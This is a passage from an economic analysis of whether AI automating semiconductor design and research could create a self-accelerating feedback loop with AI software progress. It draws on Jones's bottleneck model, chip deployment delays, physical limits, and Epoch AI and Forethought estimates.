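Jones's model has a parameter, θ, that measures how strongly the slowest tasks hold back the rest. A θ of −1 gives Amdahl's law, so making half the work infinitely fast at most doubles the overall speed. With a θ of 0, the Cobb-Douglas case, overall speed would rise without limit. If the tasks were strict complements, so that more of one is useless without more of the other, overall speed wouldn't rise at all.

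In practice a company could spend the money it saves on the slower work, so Jones assumes a fixed research budget that managers divide in the best way. If AI becomes infinitely good and costs nothing, the greatest speed-up depends only on θ and on the share of spending that went to work AI can't do. When θ is −1, it is 1 divided by the square of that share. For strict complements, it is 1 divided by the share itself. Applied to chip research, this gives:

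| What AI does, perfectly and for free | Spending on everything else | Greatest speed-up, θ = −1 | Greatest speed-up, strict complements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the human work in chip design | 82% | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| All the human work in chip design | 65% | 2.4 | 1.5 |
| All the human work in chip research | 33% | 9 | 3 |

We calculated these figures assuming that companies can use the savings to buy more test wafers and machines. If their supply were fixed and the inputs were strict complements, research wouldn't speed up at all.

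With a cap, better AI adds almost nothing once AI has removed nearly all the delay and cost of thinking, and progress depends on physical inputs again. If chips were improving at three times the historical pace, those inputs would have to grow about 20 percent a year to prevent a slowdown, compared with 6.8 percent at the historical pace. Jones similarly concludes that a surge in AI would speed up Moore's law more at first than in the long run.

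Jones cites a study of hundreds of scientific and technological fields that estimated θ to be below 0 in every field and about −1 in the median field. The study varied the people on research teams rather than the machines, so its findings may not apply to AI. Jones also suggests checking whether progress explodes when an important research task becomes vastly more efficient. Progress in economics didn't explode, even though computers now do in a minute regressions that would take a person a lifetime by hand.

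In the ITRS model, chip designers became about 300 times as productive between 1990 and 2009, but growth in transistor density did not accelerate sharply. That suggests strong bottlenecks. Some substitution is still possible, since choosing experiments better can reduce the number of test wafers, as Lam's competition showed. A substitution parameter near −1 seems more realistic for chips than either Cobb-Douglas or strict complements.

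AI can speed up research more by taking over new tasks than by getting better at the ones it already does. In one of Jones's examples, machines account for a third of research spending. If they became infinitely good at their present tasks, progress would be 2.25 times as fast. If they also took over a quarter of the human tasks, it would be 4 times as fast, and if they took over 90 percent, it would be 225 times as fast. For chips, a 225-fold speedup would require infinitely productive test factories as well as highly capable AI. But in chip design too, an AI that could do verification and architecture moderately well would probably speed up research more than a perfect layout program.

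Industry opinion on design fits the middle of this range. Forethought's *How Suddenly will AI Accelerate the Pace of AI progress?* (2025) reports interviews about a specialised AI that designs chips and thinks 100 times as fast as people. The interviewees thought it might multiply computing per dollar by 1.5 to 4 in a year and make hardware progress two to four times as fast. The low end is about the same as the 49 percent a year that Epoch AI has measured, so it would be an improvement only if it came on top of ordinary progress. They also thought a "perfect" GPU design might bring a gain of 10 to 100 times or more, but nobody knows how to find one. So far, the best published result for a block of a commercial GPU is 14 percent.

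### New chips join a large installed stock

Even much better chips add little to the world's computing power until companies install them in large numbers. Epoch AI's *AI chip production* estimates that total AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, that capacity tripled in 2025.

Suppose the stock starts at 100 units and would normally keep tripling. At the start of year 1, an AI system finishes a chip design that does twice as much work with the same wafers, memory, packaging and power. We assume the chip follows Jalapeño's schedule, with first deployment after 13 months and deployment in volume after 25. It makes up 10 percent of normal sales in year 2 and all of them from year 3, and nobody scraps old chips.

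| End of year | Stock without the new design | Stock with it | Gain | Gain if the stock normally grows 30% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 300 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 900 | 960 | 7% | 2% |
| 3 | 2,700 | 4,560 | 69% | 25% |
| 4 | 8,100 | 15,360 | 90% | 42% |

A chip that is twice as good raises total computing by only 7 percent after two years. In a fast-growing market, most of the gain arrives in the third year, but if growth slowed to 30 percent a year, less than half of the gain would have arrived after four years.

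The assumption that a new chip can quickly take over sales is realistic for Nvidia. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reports that the B300, introduced in 2025, brought in most of Nvidia's AI revenue by January 2026. But data centres could add delay. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that a very large one takes one to three years to build, although xAI finished its first Colossus in 122 days. A company can start building the data centre while engineers are still designing the chips, so the two delays can overlap.

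These delays rule out the fastest rows of the Cobb-Douglas table. A doubling every two months can't happen while a chip takes 13 months to get from tape-out to a data centre. AI could improve chips more with each generation, but it couldn't use the new chips to design their successors until they had been made. Forethought expects better AI to shorten the delays too, which is plausible for testing and construction, but wafer processing would be harder to speed up.

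Extra computing may also do little for chip design at first. If an agent can produce a small processor core for roughly $10,000, a company with a $600 million design budget can already afford many more attempts without cheaper computing. It lacks an agent that makes good architectural decisions and finds its own mistakes. Better chips help with that mainly by letting AI developers train better models, which takes longer and also depends on software.

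### How far chips can still improve

The feedback loop also depends on how much chips can still improve. Forethought estimates that chip technology could improve about 100-fold within the current paradigm, and about a million-fold if it approached Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing bits, might allow further improvement.

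If computing per dollar keeps doubling every 20 months, a 100-fold improvement takes about 11 years. A weak feedback loop wouldn't speed up progress much over that range. If AI did all the human work in chip design and r were 5, progress would speed up by 11 percent with each doubling. It would be only twice as fast by the end, and the 100-fold improvement would take about eight and a half years instead of 11.

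Progress would probably slow before the limit. As shorter number formats and other easy options run out, β rises and r falls, perhaps below 1.

The larger, million-fold improvement would make a very fast loop possible, but it would require new kinds of devices, not just better arrangements of existing ones. New devices come from process, materials and equipment research, where experiments matter most. Forethought equates a million-fold gain with about two jumps in ability the size of the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. On that scale, the 100-fold gain possible with current technology is worth less than one such jump.

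### Software moves faster, but hardware supplies it

AI is getting cheaper much faster than chips are improving. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimated for Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model scored 75 percent on a PhD-level science test at a cost of about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

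Software explains only part of this fall, because prices also reflect cheaper hardware and competition. The cost of reaching a given score falls at a rate of 75-fold a year just after a model first reaches it, and 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that developers can charge a premium for a new ability until rivals catch up. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) tried to isolate the effect of software by looking only at open models, where competition affects prices less, and dividing out the fall in hardware prices. They estimated that algorithms become about three times as efficient each year.

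Algorithms double in efficiency about 1.6 times a year, while chips double in performance per dollar about 0.6 times a year, an annual improvement of 1.49 times. During the 25 months that Jalapeño needs to go from tape-out to volume production, better algorithms alone would make AI about ten times cheaper to run. However, the estimates for algorithms are very uncertain. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, different statistical assumptions could change some estimates of software progress by nearly a factor of ten.

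Hardware therefore seems to be the less important feedback loop, but software research may run into diminishing returns sooner. The best data come from Stockfish, an open-source chess program whose developers record every test of a proposed change. Epoch AI estimates that Stockfish has an r of 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, which is slightly below the threshold of 1 for acceleration. The median estimates for four other kinds of software were above 1, but each relied on a single figure for the rate of progress. Forethought cites an estimate of 1.2 for AI software, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6.

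If r for AI software is 0.83 and the supply of computing stops growing, fully automated software research slows down, with each doubling of efficiency taking about 15 percent longer than the last. If computing keeps growing, software efficiency in the same model doubles about five times for every doubling of computing (0.83 ÷ 0.17), because extra computing supports more AI researchers, whose discoveries make it possible to run even more. A modest improvement in hardware could therefore have a large effect on AI.

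The two loops can also accelerate together when neither could do so alone. If AI does all software research and a share a of hardware research, our condition becomes

*a × r (hardware) + r (software) > 1*

With values of 5 for hardware and 0.83 for software, a would need to be only 3 or 4 percent. This result assumes a Cobb-Douglas form, so bottlenecks could still stop the acceleration. But it explains why Forethought gives the combined loops better odds than either loop alone, and why Epoch AI considers a software-only explosion harder to achieve than a joint one.

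Software research needs computing for experiments as well as for running AI researchers. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that most of OpenAI's computing in 2024 went into experiments. If a new training method has to be tested at large scale, a more efficient AI researcher can't always make the test smaller. Epoch AI also notes that hardware and software have improved at similar rates, perhaps because better hardware lets researchers try more complex algorithms.

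Most of the additional computing now comes from buying more chips rather than designing better ones, but customers can't increase their spending by nearly 70 percent a year for long. When spending growth slows, better chips will provide a larger share of the additional computing, and automated design will matter more to software research.

Peak performance may also understate what designers contribute. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Li's index of agent capacity also accounts for memory and communication between chips, which designers can improve without denser transistors.

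### Would the gains compound?

The feedback loop between AI and chip technology would probably accelerate progress eventually if AI did nearly all the thinking in semiconductor research and could replace a good part of the experiments. Historical returns to hardware research are high enough for that, and the fall in research productivity isn't a good argument against it. Forethought's 65 percent estimate for the chip technology loop seems somewhat high, though, because Jones's evidence suggests that the remaining physical work would limit the gains.

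Automated chip design alone probably would not start a significant feedback loop. With optimistic assumptions it only just passes the threshold for acceleration, and it falls short if AI does only half the work or if r is much below 5. It could still make hardware progress perhaps 1.5 to 2.5 times as fast for some years, which would be very valuable to AI developers. If AI progress accelerates sharply in the next few years, software will almost certainly be the main cause, and the chips that support it will mostly come from factories that companies have already started to build.
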